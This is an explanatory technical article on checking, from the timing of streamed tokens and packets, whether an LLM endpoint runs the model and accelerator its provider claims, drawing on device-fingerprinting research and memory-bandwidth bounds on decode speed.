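# Checking which model or hardware answered a request from the timing of its traffic

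## What the auditor wants to know and what can be observed

Most people use a large language model by sending text to an endpoint, a network address at which a company answers requests to a model it names. They have only the company's word that the named model produced the answer, and for any claim it makes about the accelerator. The accelerator is the chip that runs the model, often a graphics processor (GPU) from NVIDIA and sometimes a different design such as Google's TPU. But the answer usually arrives in small pieces over several seconds, and the pace of the pieces depends partly on the model and the chip. Anyone who records the arrival times can therefore use them to try to check the company's claims.

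A customer might pay for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 70 billion parameters, running on NVIDIA's H100 GPU. The provider could instead run the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, deliberately or by mistake. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) uses this substitution as its standard example. The provider could also run the right model on the older, slower A100. Model swaps seem to be common among resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers, and 11 of them failed a test that identifies models from the text they write. One reseller charged OpenAI's full price for GPT-5, but its answers matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters.

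### What the auditor may be asking

"Am I getting what I paid for?" hides several questions, and they need different evidence.

The auditor may want to know which of several known models answered. This task, identification, requires recordings of every candidate, labelled with its true name. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on labelled traffic from ten models, then uses it to assign one of the ten names to a new recording. If the provider is running an eleventh model, the classifier still outputs one of the ten names.

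An auditor who wants to know the size of an unknown model needs an estimate rather than a label. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the delay before an answer starts with the probabilities that some endpoints report for each token (a word or piece of a word). For open models above three billion parameters, the method estimates the number of layers and the total parameter count with an average error of up to about 53%. On a 70-billion-parameter model, that is an error of about 37 billion, so the estimate would usually rule out 8 billion parameters but not 50 billion. The method needs more than 200 billion tokens. It uses only 10 million of them for timing and nearly all the rest to find the model's internal width, which is needed to solve the timing formula. At an illustrative price of $1 per million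 tokens, the timing would cost $10 and the width about $200,000.

In the accelerator question, the model is fixed and the chip varies. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) compared the same Llama-7B model on an A100 and an H100, and the H100 processed new prompts significantly faster. Inferring the chip from a measured speed is harder. In *This Is Taking Too Long*, Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026) timed two Mistral models on six kinds of NVIDIA GPU and then timed the same models through Mistral's own service. One model's time per token was close to that of the H100 and H200 group, and the other's was slightly slower. Their abstract presents this as a way to infer the GPU, but in the body they concede that they cannot make evidence-based statements about which GPUs Mistral uses. A small model on an old chip can produce tokens at the same pace as a larger model on a new one, so an auditor has to know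 or assume the model to infer the chip.

The easiest question for an auditor to answer is whether an endpoint has changed since last week, because this requires only older recordings of the same endpoint. However, a change in timing doesn't prove that the provider has substituted another model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing fault in August 2025 that sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. The fault initially affected about 0.8% of requests. That share grew after a routine load-balancing change on 29 August and reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. If the timing shifted along with the routing, an auditor could have correctly detected a change that week, but the cause would have been the routing fault rather than a substitute model.

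Most customers want verification, a yes-or-no answer about one specific claim. This differs from identification with a single candidate because the alternative is everything else the provider might be running, and the auditor must also know how much an honest provider's timing can vary. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for auditing models from their text, starts from the observation that honest providers serve the same model in different ways. This variation is a bigger problem for timing than for text. For example, Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and aims for equal quality of answers on all three, but that doesn't guarantee equal speed. A claim that names only the model is true on any of these chips, while naming the chip as well reduces the number of permitted configurations, meaning ways of serving the model that would leave the claim true. Honest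 timing then varies less, so a substitute's timing is less likely to fall within the honest range.

The auditor has to settle some of these boundaries before measuring anything. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits, is the awkward case. A model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, and the smaller version usually generates text faster. *AgentProv* (2026) lists a quantised variant among the things that may sit behind an endpoint in place of the advertised model, along with a cheaper model trained to imitate it and a wrapper that passes requests to some other model. Only some customers would object to a 4-bit version, so if the contract doesn't mention quantisation, a suspiciously fast answer may have an innocent explanation.

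The provider may also cheat on only some of the requests. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, write the output of such an endpoint as a mixture,

$$Q_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)\,P + \varepsilon R,$$

where $P$ is the distribution of answers from the claimed model, $R$ that of the substitute, and $\varepsilon$ the share of requests diverted. Detecting that $\varepsilon$ is above zero, estimating it and naming $R$ are separate tasks, each asking for more than the one before. Their audit reads text, but the same mixture describes arrival times. Suppose the claimed model takes 30 milliseconds per token, the substitute takes 10, and the provider diverts one answer in ten. If the answers are equally long, the average falls from 30 to 28 milliseconds, a difference that a quiet afternoon could also produce. Plotted answer by answer, the same data would fall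 into two clusters, at least while other delays stay small.

### The path of one streamed answer

Between the customer pressing "send" and the last packet arriving, delay builds up in several places, and different parties control it.

The request first crosses the network to the provider, perhaps through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to other companies' models. It then waits in a queue until the accelerator has room. The wait depends on how many other people are sending requests and on the provider's scheduler, the software that sets the order in which requests run. The customer has little control over the wait beyond choosing a quiet hour.

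The next stage is prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of the answer. The customer controls the length of the prompt, and a longer prompt takes more work. The model and the accelerator determine how fast that work goes. The accelerator also stores intermediate results for every token so far in the KV cache, and later steps reread them instead of recomputing them. Many providers keep these results after the answer is finished, so a new prompt that starts with exactly the same words as an earlier one can skip part of its prefill. The answer then starts sooner even if the model and chip haven't changed.

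The time to first token is the delay between sending the request and receiving the first token. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes it as mostly queueing plus prefill. The customer sees only the total, so a long delay can mean a large model or a long queue.

After the first token the model switches to decode, in which it produces one token per step and each step needs the result of the previous one. The interval between two consecutive tokens is the inter-token time. For an auditor it has a practical advantage: a 300-token answer contains 299 inter-token times and only one time to first token. It is still not a clean reading of model and chip. Accelerators rarely work for one customer at a time; they advance a batch, a set of requests that move forward together in each step, and a bigger batch generally makes the step longer. The provider sets the limits on the batch, and other customers'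 demand fills it. Yan and Zhang write the total time a user waits for an answer of $N$ tokens as

$$\text{time to first token} + \sum_{i=2}^{N} (\text{inter-token time})_i .$$

The provider's streaming code then sends the tokens over the network. According to *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), most services send each token as soon as it is generated, to keep the delay low. But Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Have Rhythm*, allow for packets that hold several tokens. The observer therefore measures the time between packets (the inter-arrival time) and has to infer the time between tokens (the inter-token time). For example, if a model generates a token every 20 milliseconds and the service sends them in groups of four, a packet arrives every 80 milliseconds, the same as for a model a quarter as fast whose tokens are sent singly. Packet sizes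 help to tell the two apart because four tokens take more bytes than one, but each packet also has a fixed overhead, so its size is not proportional to the number of tokens.

The server encrypts the packets before sending them, normally with TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages. Encryption adds little delay and hides the words, but an observer can still see the packets' sizes and times. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or used only this information to infer the topic of users' prompts on 28 popular models, often with near-perfect accuracy. This is alarming for privacy, and it also makes the auditor's job harder, because the traffic varies with the subject of the conversation as well as with the model.

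The last stretch is the network between provider and observer, which neither the provider nor the customer fully controls. Alhazbi and colleagues model the arrival of a packet as its time of generation $t_i$ plus a latency $l$ and a random jitter $\epsilon_i$. Subtracting neighbouring arrivals gives

$$(t_{i+1} + l + \epsilon_{i+1}) - (t_i + l + \epsilon_i) = (t_{i+1} - t_i) + (\epsilon_{i+1} - \epsilon_i).$$

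Distance from the data centre delays every token equally, so the first token arrives later but the gaps between tokens do not change, provided the route stays the same during the answer. Jitter does change the gaps, because a single late packet makes the gap before it too long and the gap after it too short.

A gateway can also add delay deliberately. Yan and Zhang's system does this to protect privacy. It delays every piece of an answer by the same amount, which hides whether the start of the prompt was already in the cache. This increases the time to first token but leaves the gaps between pieces unchanged. Delaying only the first token would not work as well, because the tokens queued behind it would come out in a burst.

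### Who can observe and who can probe

Passive observation means recording traffic that exists anyway. Active probing means choosing the prompts, sending them and timing what comes back.

A network operator, such as an internet provider or a company's own IT department, can only observe passively unless it also opens an account with the AI provider. Pouryousef and colleagues assume that such an observer has only the time, size and direction of each packet, so it has no text from which to count tokens. It also doesn't know the prompt, which matters because the gaps between packets from the same model differed by type of prompt in their recordings. They caution that those gaps cannot separate the time spent generating tokens from the effects of serving and packetisation. They hold the prompt fixed to isolate the influence of the model, which someone watching strangers' traffic cannot do. They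 also assume that the observer can tell where one exchange ends and the next begins.

The customer is much better placed because they see the text as well as the timing. If the model's tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) is public, the customer can count the tokens in each piece and undo the grouping. They can also send an identical prompt every hour for a week, ask for answers of a fixed length, or begin each prompt with random characters so that no cached opening shortens the prefill. Running a packet recorder on the same computer also lets them see what the network operator sees. The main risk is that the customer's own software distorts the timings. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) probed ten commercial gateways using a client that retried failed requests up to 15 times, and the recorded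 duration included the failed attempts and the pauses between them.

An outside auditor starts in neither position. The auditor usually opens an account and becomes a customer, ideally while also timing a reference endpoint, a deployment whose model and hardware the auditor knows. But a provider who spots the auditor's account can treat it better than the others. Zhang and colleagues did not contact the companies during their audit of resellers because doing so might have changed how the endpoints behaved. Alternatively, ordinary customers can hand over recordings of their normal traffic. This makes special treatment harder, but the auditor again can't control the prompts.

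The distinction between passive and active methods is less sharp in practice. Alhazbi and colleagues call their method passive, and it does need only the traffic to recognise a model. But to train the classifier, they first had to send prompts to every model on their list. An operator who wants to recognise models from traffic at a router must therefore have used each of them, or have training data from someone who did.

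How finely the observer times each response also matters. The reseller audit by Zhang and colleagues compared the spread of response times at each endpoint with the spread at the official one. The two GPT-5 endpoints whose text matched GLM-4-9B stayed below twice the official spread. Gemini-2.5-pro, whose text matched the claimed model at all three resellers, had 2.5 to 4.7 times the official spread on a set of competition mathematics problems. Ranking the endpoints by unstable latency would therefore have flagged the wrong ones. Lin and colleagues treat latency only as a supporting signal because load, routing, the model and the network all affect it. They timed each request as a whole, which combines the effects of the queue, the length of the answer and every decode step in one number. A client that timestamps each piece of the response as it arrives can at least separate the wait for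 the first token from the speed of the rest.

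## How packet timing has been used to recognise network devices

Network engineers were recognising devices by the timing of their packets well before companies sold access to large language models. One common reason was to detect fraud. A device on a Wi-Fi network identifies itself by its MAC address, a number that the manufacturer assigns to the network card but that the owner can change in software. Someone at an airport can copy the address of a laptop whose owner has paid for access and use the connection for free. The address doesn't prove which device is connected, just as the model name on an endpoint doesn't prove which model is answering. To check the device, the operator can record how the paying laptop spaces its transmissions and store statistics on their arrival times, called a timing signature, to compare with later traffic.

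### Building a signature and comparing it

*An empirical study of passive 802.11 Device Fingerprinting* (Neumann, Heen and Onno, 2012) describes a method simple enough to work through by hand. (802.11 is the technical name for Wi-Fi.) The observer uses an ordinary wireless card, which listens on one channel and sends nothing. For every frame, the unit in which Wi-Fi devices transmit, the card records the size, the transmission rate and the time at which reception ended. The method works on encrypted traffic because it never reads the contents. The receiving card produces these values itself, so a sender would have to transmit differently to change them and couldn't falsify them by editing a field in the frame.

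Neumann and colleagues tried five quantities: transmission rate, frame size, the time a device waits before using a free channel, transmission time and inter-arrival time. The last two did best overall. Transmission time is how long a frame occupies the channel:

$$tt_i = \frac{size_i}{rate_i}$$

A 1,500-byte frame contains 12,000 bits, so sending it at 54 megabits per second takes about 222 microseconds. The inter-arrival time is the interval between the ends of two consecutive frames, $t_i - t_{i-1}$, and the method attributes it to the sender of the later frame.

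The earlier frame, which marks the start of the interval, may come from another device. Suppose laptop A sends some data, the access point acknowledges it, and A sends more. A's new interval begins when the acknowledgement ends, so it covers only A's wait and A's transmission. But on a busy channel, other devices keep transmitting while A waits, so A's intervals depend on how much those devices are sending.

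The next step is to sort each device's values into histograms, with a separate one for each type of frame. Data frames carry the user's traffic, for instance, while probe requests ask which access points are nearby. Every histogram gets a weight equal to that frame type's share of the device's traffic. To compare an unknown device $c$ with a reference device $r$, the method calculates the cosine similarity of each pair of histograms,

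$$\text{sim}(c,r)=\frac{\sum_j c_j r_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j c_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j r_j^2}},$$

where $c_j$ and $r_j$ are the shares of frames in bin $j$. Identical histograms score 1, and histograms with no bin in common score 0. (The published formula subtracts this fraction from 1, which must be a slip, because the text also gives 1 as the score for identical signatures.) The method then multiplies each score by the reference device's weight for that frame type and adds up the results.

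Here is an invented example with three bins and two known laptops.

| Device | Frame type | Weight | Under 0.5 ms | 0.5 to 1 ms | Over 1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop A | Data | 0.9 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Laptop A | Probe request | 0.1 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Laptop B | Data | 0.9 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Laptop B | Probe request | 0.1 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Unknown | Data | | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Unknown | Probe request | | 0% | 50% | 50% |

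For data frames, the unknown device's similarity to laptop A is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.6+0.4\times0.3+0.1\times0.1}{\sqrt{0.5^2+0.4^2+0.1^2}\,\sqrt{0.6^2+0.3^2+0.1^2}}=\frac{0.43}{0.4395}\approx 0.978.$$

The same calculation for probe requests gives 0.857, so laptop A's total is 0.9 × 0.978 + 0.1 × 0.857 ≈ 0.966. Laptop B scores 0.676 on data frames and 1 on probe requests, for a total of about 0.708, so the method picks A. B's perfect match on probe requests adds little to its total because they make up only a tenth of its traffic.

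Cosine similarity ignores how far apart two bins are. If all of a reference device's frames are in the first bin and all of the unknown device's frames are in the second, the score is 0, even if their timings differ by only a few microseconds and fall on either side of a bin boundary. A small uniform slowdown can therefore lower the score as much as a completely different device would. The histogram also discards the order of the intervals, so it can't show repeating patterns. Neumann and colleagues accepted this loss because they wanted to compare the five quantities rather than find the best signal processing.

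### Results in an office and at a conference

The researchers tested the method on four recordings. One covers seven hours at SIGCOMM 2008, a computer-networking conference. Another is the first hour of that recording, so the two conference results are not independent. The other two are from the researchers' own office, seven hours on one day and one hour on another. The reference signatures came from the first hour of each long recording and the first 20 minutes of each short one. The researchers split the rest into five-minute windows and tried to match the devices in each window, requiring at least 50 frames for every signature.

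Each signature went through two tests. The similarity test returns every reference device that scores above a threshold, and the area under the curve summarises its performance over all thresholds. A value of 50% doesn't mean guessing here, because this is not the standard version of that measure. The identification test returns a single device, and its false positive rate is the share of unknown devices that it misidentifies.

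| | Conference, 7 hours | Conference, 1 hour | Office, 7 hours | Office, 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference devices | 188 | 97 | 158 | 120 |
| Area under curve, transmission time | 80.7% | 79.4% | 95.0% | 82.9% |
| Area under curve, inter-arrival time | 62.7% | 72.5% | 93.7% | 80.1% |
| Identified at false positive rate 0.01, transmission time | 0% | 0% | 56.1% | 43.4% |
| Identified at false positive rate 0.01, inter-arrival time | 15.9% | 6.4% | 48.0% | 21.5% |
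| Identified at false positive rate 0.1, inter-arrival time | 20.4% | 32.2% | 56.7% | 27.5% |

Transmission time has a larger area under the curve than inter-arrival time in all four recordings. In the conference recordings, however, it identified no devices at the stricter error rate, while inter-arrival time identified only 6.4 to 15.9% of devices. An auditor who saw only the area under the curve would therefore choose the wrong quantity for that setting.

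Neumann and colleagues attribute the drop to movement. People at a conference carry their laptops around, which changes the signal, and the wireless card adjusts its transmission rate in response. A higher rate shortens transmission time, so moving a laptop to another room can change its signature even if the laptop itself stays the same. The number of devices doesn't explain the drop, since the office recordings had about as many.

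### Recording on the wired side

A Wi-Fi listener has to be within radio range, whereas someone auditing an AI endpoint is more likely to be far away and sees packets only after several pieces of network equipment have handled them. GTID, a system from the Georgia Institute of Technology, partly reproduces that situation because it records traffic from wireless devices on the wired side of the access point. *A Passive Technique for Fingerprinting Wireless Devices with Wired-side Observations* (Uluagac, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2013) introduced the system, and *GTID* (Radhakrishnan, Uluagac and Beyah, 2015) extended the work to 37 devices, including phones, netbooks, printers and games consoles.

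GTID collects 2,500 inter-arrival times and sorts them into 300 bins. A small neural network uses the 300 values to give each known device a closeness score between 0 and 1. GTID then compares the highest score with that device's scores from earlier correct matches. If the new score falls in the bottom tenth of those, GTID rejects the match and uses a second network to try to identify the type of device instead. If that fails too, GTID returns "unknown". Customers who want to verify a claim need this option, which is missing from a classifier that can only choose among the names it was trained on.

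When the true device was among the trained ones, GTID's recall (the share of a device's samples it labels correctly) averaged 94% in an isolated testbed and 74% on a live campus network at peak hours. When the tests also included devices missing from the database, the averages fell to 78% and 60%. The papers also report accuracy, which is much higher (95% on campus where recall was 74%) because it also counts correct rejections, so with ten devices, a program that always answered "not this one" would be 90% accurate.

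GTID was worse at recognising a type of device, such as an Asus netbook, than at recognising one particular netbook, even though the first task looks easier. Its average recall for device types was 67% in the testbed and 68% on campus, probably because it was trained on too few devices of each type. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained it on more of the Asus netbooks, its recall for that type went up. A signature learned from one device includes that device's quirks, so a signature measured on a single H100 server may not hold for other H100 servers.

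Two features of the tests probably make GTID look better than it is. The researchers trained it on the first half of each one-hour capture and tested it on the second half, so a signature was never more than an hour old, and they left long-term stability for later work. They also tested each device with only one application at a time.

GTID is considered unsuitable for identification across the internet, because buffering in switches and routers destroys the fine timing. This is less of a problem for language models, because the interval between two tokens is often tens of milliseconds, while GTID depends on differences that can be as small as microseconds. A random delay of 300 microseconds could hide the differences GTID relies on, but it would change a 20-millisecond interval between tokens by only 1.5%.

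### Clock skew

Four Asus netbooks of the same model sent small packets at nominal intervals of 10 milliseconds, but their average inter-arrival times differed. Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute this to clock skew, the tiny error in the rate at which a computer's clock runs. Unlike the shape of a histogram, clock skew identifies an individual physical machine.

Kohno, Broido and Claffy (2005), in *Remote Physical Device Fingerprinting*, showed how to measure it from a distance. Many computers write a reading of their own clock into each packet, as an optional part of TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. The observer notes the time $t_i$ at which packet $i$ arrives and the sender's reading $T_i$, in ticks. If the sender's clock should tick $Hz$ times a second, then

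$$x_i = t_i - t_1,\qquad y_i = \frac{T_i - T_1}{Hz} - x_i .$$

Here $x_i$ is the elapsed time on the observer's clock and $y_i$ is how much time the sender's clock has gained on it. The points $(x_i, y_i)$ lie roughly along a line whose slope is the skew. Network delay can only make packets late, so Kohno and colleagues choose the line that lies on or above every point while staying as close to the points as possible on average. They measure the slope in parts per million (ppm). A clock that runs 50 ppm fast gains about four seconds a day.

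One study measured the clock skews of 69 seemingly identical Windows PCs in a university computer room for 38 days. The skews ranged from about −6 to 49 ppm, while one machine's daily estimates typically stayed within about 1 ppm of each other. Some machines were easy to tell apart and others were not. Using a separate recording of internet traffic, the study estimated that a passive observer learns at least six bits of information about a device, enough to sort devices into about 64 equally likely groups. The estimates for one laptop differed by at most 0.67 ppm when it connected from homes, a library and campuses on both North American coasts.

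Software still had some effect on clock skew. Under Windows XP, the laptop's skew changed when it switched to battery power. Five virtual machines on one computer had skews above 400 ppm that varied over time, unlike those of real machines.

Clock skew would be a poor way to check which model or chip sits behind an endpoint. If the provider replaces a broken server with an identical one, the skew changes even though the model and chip are the same. Skew also wouldn't show that the provider had loaded a smaller model onto the same server. The measured clock may even belong to a gateway or another machine that handles the TCP connection in front of the server with the accelerator.

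Kohno and colleagues also estimated clock skew from packet arrival times alone. For a machine that sent packets in clusters about 100 milliseconds apart, they got 175.6 ppm, compared with 175.2 ppm from the timestamps. This method needs a sender that follows a fixed timetable, so that the observer can compare the intended interval with the actual one. A language model has no such timetable, because it produces each token when the calculation finishes.

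### What the signature depended on

Histograms of inter-arrival times contain information about hardware. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues changed a processor's cache configuration or clock frequency, the distribution changed. However, Neumann and colleagues found that much of the distribution's shape comes from factors other than hardware.

Random backoff is one cause of timing differences between devices. Wi-Fi devices share a channel, so before sending, a device waits for silence and then for a random number of short time slots. This keeps devices from all transmitting at once. The card or its driver (the software that controls the card) chooses the number. Neumann and colleagues tested two devices from different manufacturers, one at a time, in a metal cage that blocks outside signals. Each device sent the same stream of data. One sometimes transmitted in an extra slot before the 16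 that the standard defines, and the two devices also spread their frames over the slots differently. Both the card and the driver changed between tests, so the experiment doesn't show which was responsible.

A second experiment changed a setting but kept the same laptop, card and driver. Wi-Fi devices can reserve the channel before sending a large frame by first transmitting a short "request to send" (RTS), and some drivers let the user choose the frame size above which this happens. With RTS off, every data frame followed a random backoff. With the threshold at 2,000 bytes, only the requests followed a random backoff, and the large data frames came after a short fixed gap. This changed the shape of the histogram.

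Transmission rate also mattered. When the researchers included frames sent at all rates, the device that changed its rate more often produced a completely different histogram.

In one comparison, two netbooks of the same model ran the same operating system with the same updates, at the same time and in the same place, but their histograms of broadcast frames (frames addressed to everyone on the network) had clearly different peaks. The difference came from background software. Two network services on one netbook produced peaks at about 950 and 1,200 microseconds, while the other netbook was running a different set of services. Such a difference helps to catch a thief who has copied a MAC address, because it separates two machines that would otherwise look alike, but a check of the netbooks' model would be wrong to treat them as different.

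In some cases, nearly all of the timing signature comes from the driver. Franklin, McCoy and colleagues (2006), in *Passive Data Link Layer 802.11 Wireless Device Driver Fingerprinting*, timed only the probe requests that devices send when they look for access points. The Wi-Fi standard leaves much of this search to the driver's programmers, so drivers do it in many different ways. With one Cisco driver, for example, about 68% of the gaps between requests averaged 0.16 seconds, 23% averaged 1.7 seconds and 10% averaged 50 seconds. Franklin and colleagues identified 17 drivers with an accuracy of 77 to 96%, depending on the network. Some cards work with more than one driver, so the MAC address can reveal the card's maker while the timing reveals which driver the card is using.

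The operating system had a similar effect on GTID. Uluagac and colleagues compared the same Lenovo laptops under Ubuntu and Windows, and found that the distribution of inter-arrival times changed. GTID then labelled the known devices "unknown", as it also did when a demanding program kept the processor busy. The researchers count this as a success because they imagine an attacker trying to disguise a device. But GTID would also label a device "unknown" if an honest owner installed Windows or ran a heavy program.

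### What happens after an update

Neumann and colleagues left the effect of device updates for later study. Several groups have since looked at updates or settings, mostly on small connected devices such as cameras and smart plugs, and mostly with signatures that use more than timing.

*IoT Sentinel* (2016) describes a system that recognises IoT devices from their network behaviour. Only three of its test devices received software updates during the experiment, and all three had distinguishable fingerprints before and after the update.

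*Who's in Control of Your Control System?* (Formby, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016), a study of electricity substations, comes closest to a controlled experiment on timing alone. It measured the time between a device's acknowledgement of a request and its reply, which depends on how long the device takes to process the request. The study took about 700 measurements of one physical device in each of three configurations: all extra settings on, all off, and just overcurrent protection on. A neural network distinguished the first configuration from the second perfectly, but it distinguished the third from the second only about 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The hardware was the same throughout, so software load alone can change the timing by anything from a barely detectable amount to an unmistakable one.

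The signatures also continued to classify the devices with high accuracy more than a year after the first recordings, even though the utility had replaced the substation's main router and was polling its devices more often. At a different substation, accuracy settled at around 90%. These simple devices do one job on a very quiet network, with about 0.01% of its capacity in use, so their conditions are very different from those of a commercial AI service.

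Andrews, Oikonomou and colleagues (2025), in *IoT Firmware Version Identification Using Transfer Learning with Twin Neural Networks*, set out to detect updates deliberately. They recorded 12 connected devices for 11 days while some of them changed firmware, the software built into a device. Their system summarises the sizes and timing of packets, turns the summary into a greyscale image, and uses a neural network to score how much two images differ. It then asks whether the scores have shifted by more than the device's usual variation, using a measure called Hedges' $g$:

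$$g = \frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{s_p}\,J,$$

where $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the average scores in the two periods, $s_p$ is their pooled standard deviation, and $J$ is a small correction for sample size. If the average moves from 0.10 to 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.10, then $g$ is about 0.5 in size, conventionally a medium effect. A device with erratic traffic has a larger $s_p$ and so needs a larger shift to trigger an alarm. The system recognised unchanged versions with 95.83% accuracy and version changes with 84.38%. Some updates left no visible trace in the traffic at all. With so few devices and only 11 days, the percentages are rough, but the idea of judging a change against the device's own normal variation would suit an AI endpoint too.

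*DeviceRadar* (2024) seems to suggest otherwise. It reports that a model built in March lost very little accuracy over six months, even though the devices' firmware, software or servers may have been updated.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Andrews and colleagues point out that an updated device usually still resembles its earlier version more than any other device in the training set. For example, a camera with new firmware still looks more like a camera than a thermostat. Closed-set accuracy, the share of correct labels when the true answer is known to be among the trained candidates, can therefore stay high through many updates. Verification is more sensitive to updates, because a small shift can take a true claim outside the accepted range.

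An auditor of AI endpoints may need to distinguish two generations of NVIDIA GPU running the same model, which differ much less than a camera and a thermostat. An update could therefore move a signature towards the wrong label even when all the candidate devices are known. None of these device studies measures that risk for a driver update, because none changes only the driver on one machine and repeats the measurement. They do show that a timing signature depends on the whole configuration, including hardware, drivers, settings, background software and load. An auditor should therefore record the configuration with each stored signature. This is possible on a reference endpoint, but a provider's customers can rarely see which driver or settings are in use.

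## Calculating the timing a claimed model and chip should produce

An auditor can estimate how fast the claimed model should run on the claimed chip without testing it. Chip makers publish how quickly their accelerators read memory and do arithmetic, and developers of open models publish their models' dimensions. The auditor can use these numbers to calculate the shortest time a token could take, even for hardware too expensive to rent.

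### The lower bound on a decode step

To produce one token, a model passes a list of numbers through all its layers and multiplies it by the weights of each layer in turn. The weights sit in the accelerator's main memory. The chip's fast internal memory holds only about 50 megabytes on an H100, far too little to keep billions of weights for the next step, so the chip reads all of them again for every token. It also rereads the KV cache. If $W$ is the size of the weights in bytes, $K$ the size of the cache and $B$ the memory bandwidth (how many bytes the chip can read per second), then for a single request

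$$t_{\text{decode}} \ge \frac{W+K}{B}.$$

$W$ is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. The cache takes slightly more work:

$$K = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head size} \times \text{tokens so far} \times \text{bytes per number}.$$

The factor of 2 is there because the model stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. It uses them in attention, the part of each layer that relates a token to the ones before it. Each layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, side by side. NVIDIA's benchmark settings give Llama 2 70B 80 layers and eight key-value heads, and each head works with 128 numbers. That makes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840 numbers per token, or about 0.33 megabytes at 16 bits each.

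After 2,000 tokens, the cache is therefore about 0.66 gigabytes, less than 1% of the 70 gigabytes that the weights take at 8 bits. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the cache can rival or exceed the weights at long context. For this model, a single request would need around 214,000 tokens for its cache to match the weights, so the auditor can ignore the cache in an ordinary conversation.

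The chip has to do arithmetic as well, about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. It can do this while it reads, so Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, takes whichever of the two times is longer. With $N$ parameters and a chip that performs $C$ operations per second, a short conversation gives

$$t_{\text{decode}} \approx \max\left(\frac{W}{B},\ \frac{2N}{C}\right).$$

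For a single request, reading the model's weights takes far longer than doing the arithmetic. A pair of H100s running a 70-billion-parameter model in 8 bits needs about 0.035 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token, and about 300 times as long to read the weights.

### One speed, several explanations

NVIDIA lists a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100 SXM, the usual data-centre version, and NVIDIA lists 4.8 for the newer H200. Suppose a provider stores a 70-billion-parameter model in 8 bits and splits it over two H100s, which read their halves at the same time. The bound is

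$$\frac{70\ \text{GB}}{2 \times 3.35\ \text{TB/s}} \approx 10.4\ \text{ms per token}.$$

On two H200s it is 70 / 9.6, or about 7.3 milliseconds. The newer chip's time is visibly shorter, so this looks promising so far.

But if the provider stores the same model in 4 bits and runs it on one H100, the chip reads 35 gigabytes at 3.35 terabytes per second, which again takes about 10.4 milliseconds. The calculated speed is the same, even though the provider uses half as many chips and gives the customer a more heavily compressed model. A different model with 35 billion parameters, stored in 16 bits and run on two H100s, would also take about 10.4 milliseconds.

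Checking a claim by measuring speed is difficult mainly because the formula contains only the ratio of bytes to bandwidth. An auditor who measures one speed learns that ratio at best. To identify the model from it, the auditor also has to know the hardware, the number of chips and the precision of the weights.

The claim "runs on H100s" could refer to more than one version of the chip. NVIDIA also sells an H100 NVL with 3.9 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and two of those would lower the bound to 9.0 milliseconds.

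The number of chips matters more, and customers rarely know it. Adding chips shortens the reading time, but the chips then have to combine their partial results repeatedly for each token. Erdil's approximation gives 8 microseconds per exchange for two GPUs in one server. Two exchanges per layer are enough with so few chips, so 80 layers add about 1.3 milliseconds. In theory, the two setups in the example can now be told apart, because the pair of H100s needs 11.7 milliseconds and the single H100 still needs 10.4. In practice, software differences usually change the timing by more than this gap.

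These exchanges also limit how much faster a small model can be. Erdil calculates the best speed a provider could reach with any number of chips, and finds that the time per token at that speed grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. Llama-3-70B has almost nine times as many parameters as the 8-billion version. On the same chips, it would be almost nine times slower under the simple formula, but only about three times slower under the square-root rule. Published speeds from 2024 are closer to the square-root rule. The fastest provider on NVIDIA hardware reached about 400 tokens per second with the small model and 150 with the large one. An auditor looking for this substitution should therefore expect a smaller increase in speed than the ratio of the parameter counts.

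### Real systems are slower than the bound

Software can't make a decode step faster than the time it takes to read the weights, so an auditor can use this bound to refute some claims. If a provider claims to run the 70-billion-parameter model in 16 bits on two H100s, the weights take up 140 gigabytes and the bound is 20.9 milliseconds. An endpoint that steadily needs only 12 milliseconds per token can't be running that configuration unless it uses speculative decoding. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them together, so one step can yield more than one token. The claim must also include the number of chips, because with eight H100s the bound falls to 5.2 milliseconds and 12 milliseconds per token is possible.

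A speed slower than the bound is much harder to interpret. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed single requests to three models of seven to eight billion parameters on four NVIDIA GPUs. The L4, a cheap card with 0.3 terabytes per second of bandwidth, came close to the bound for Qwen-2.5-7B, taking about 63 milliseconds per token where the bound is 51. The H100 took 17 milliseconds where the bound is about 4.6, so it used only 27% of its bandwidth.

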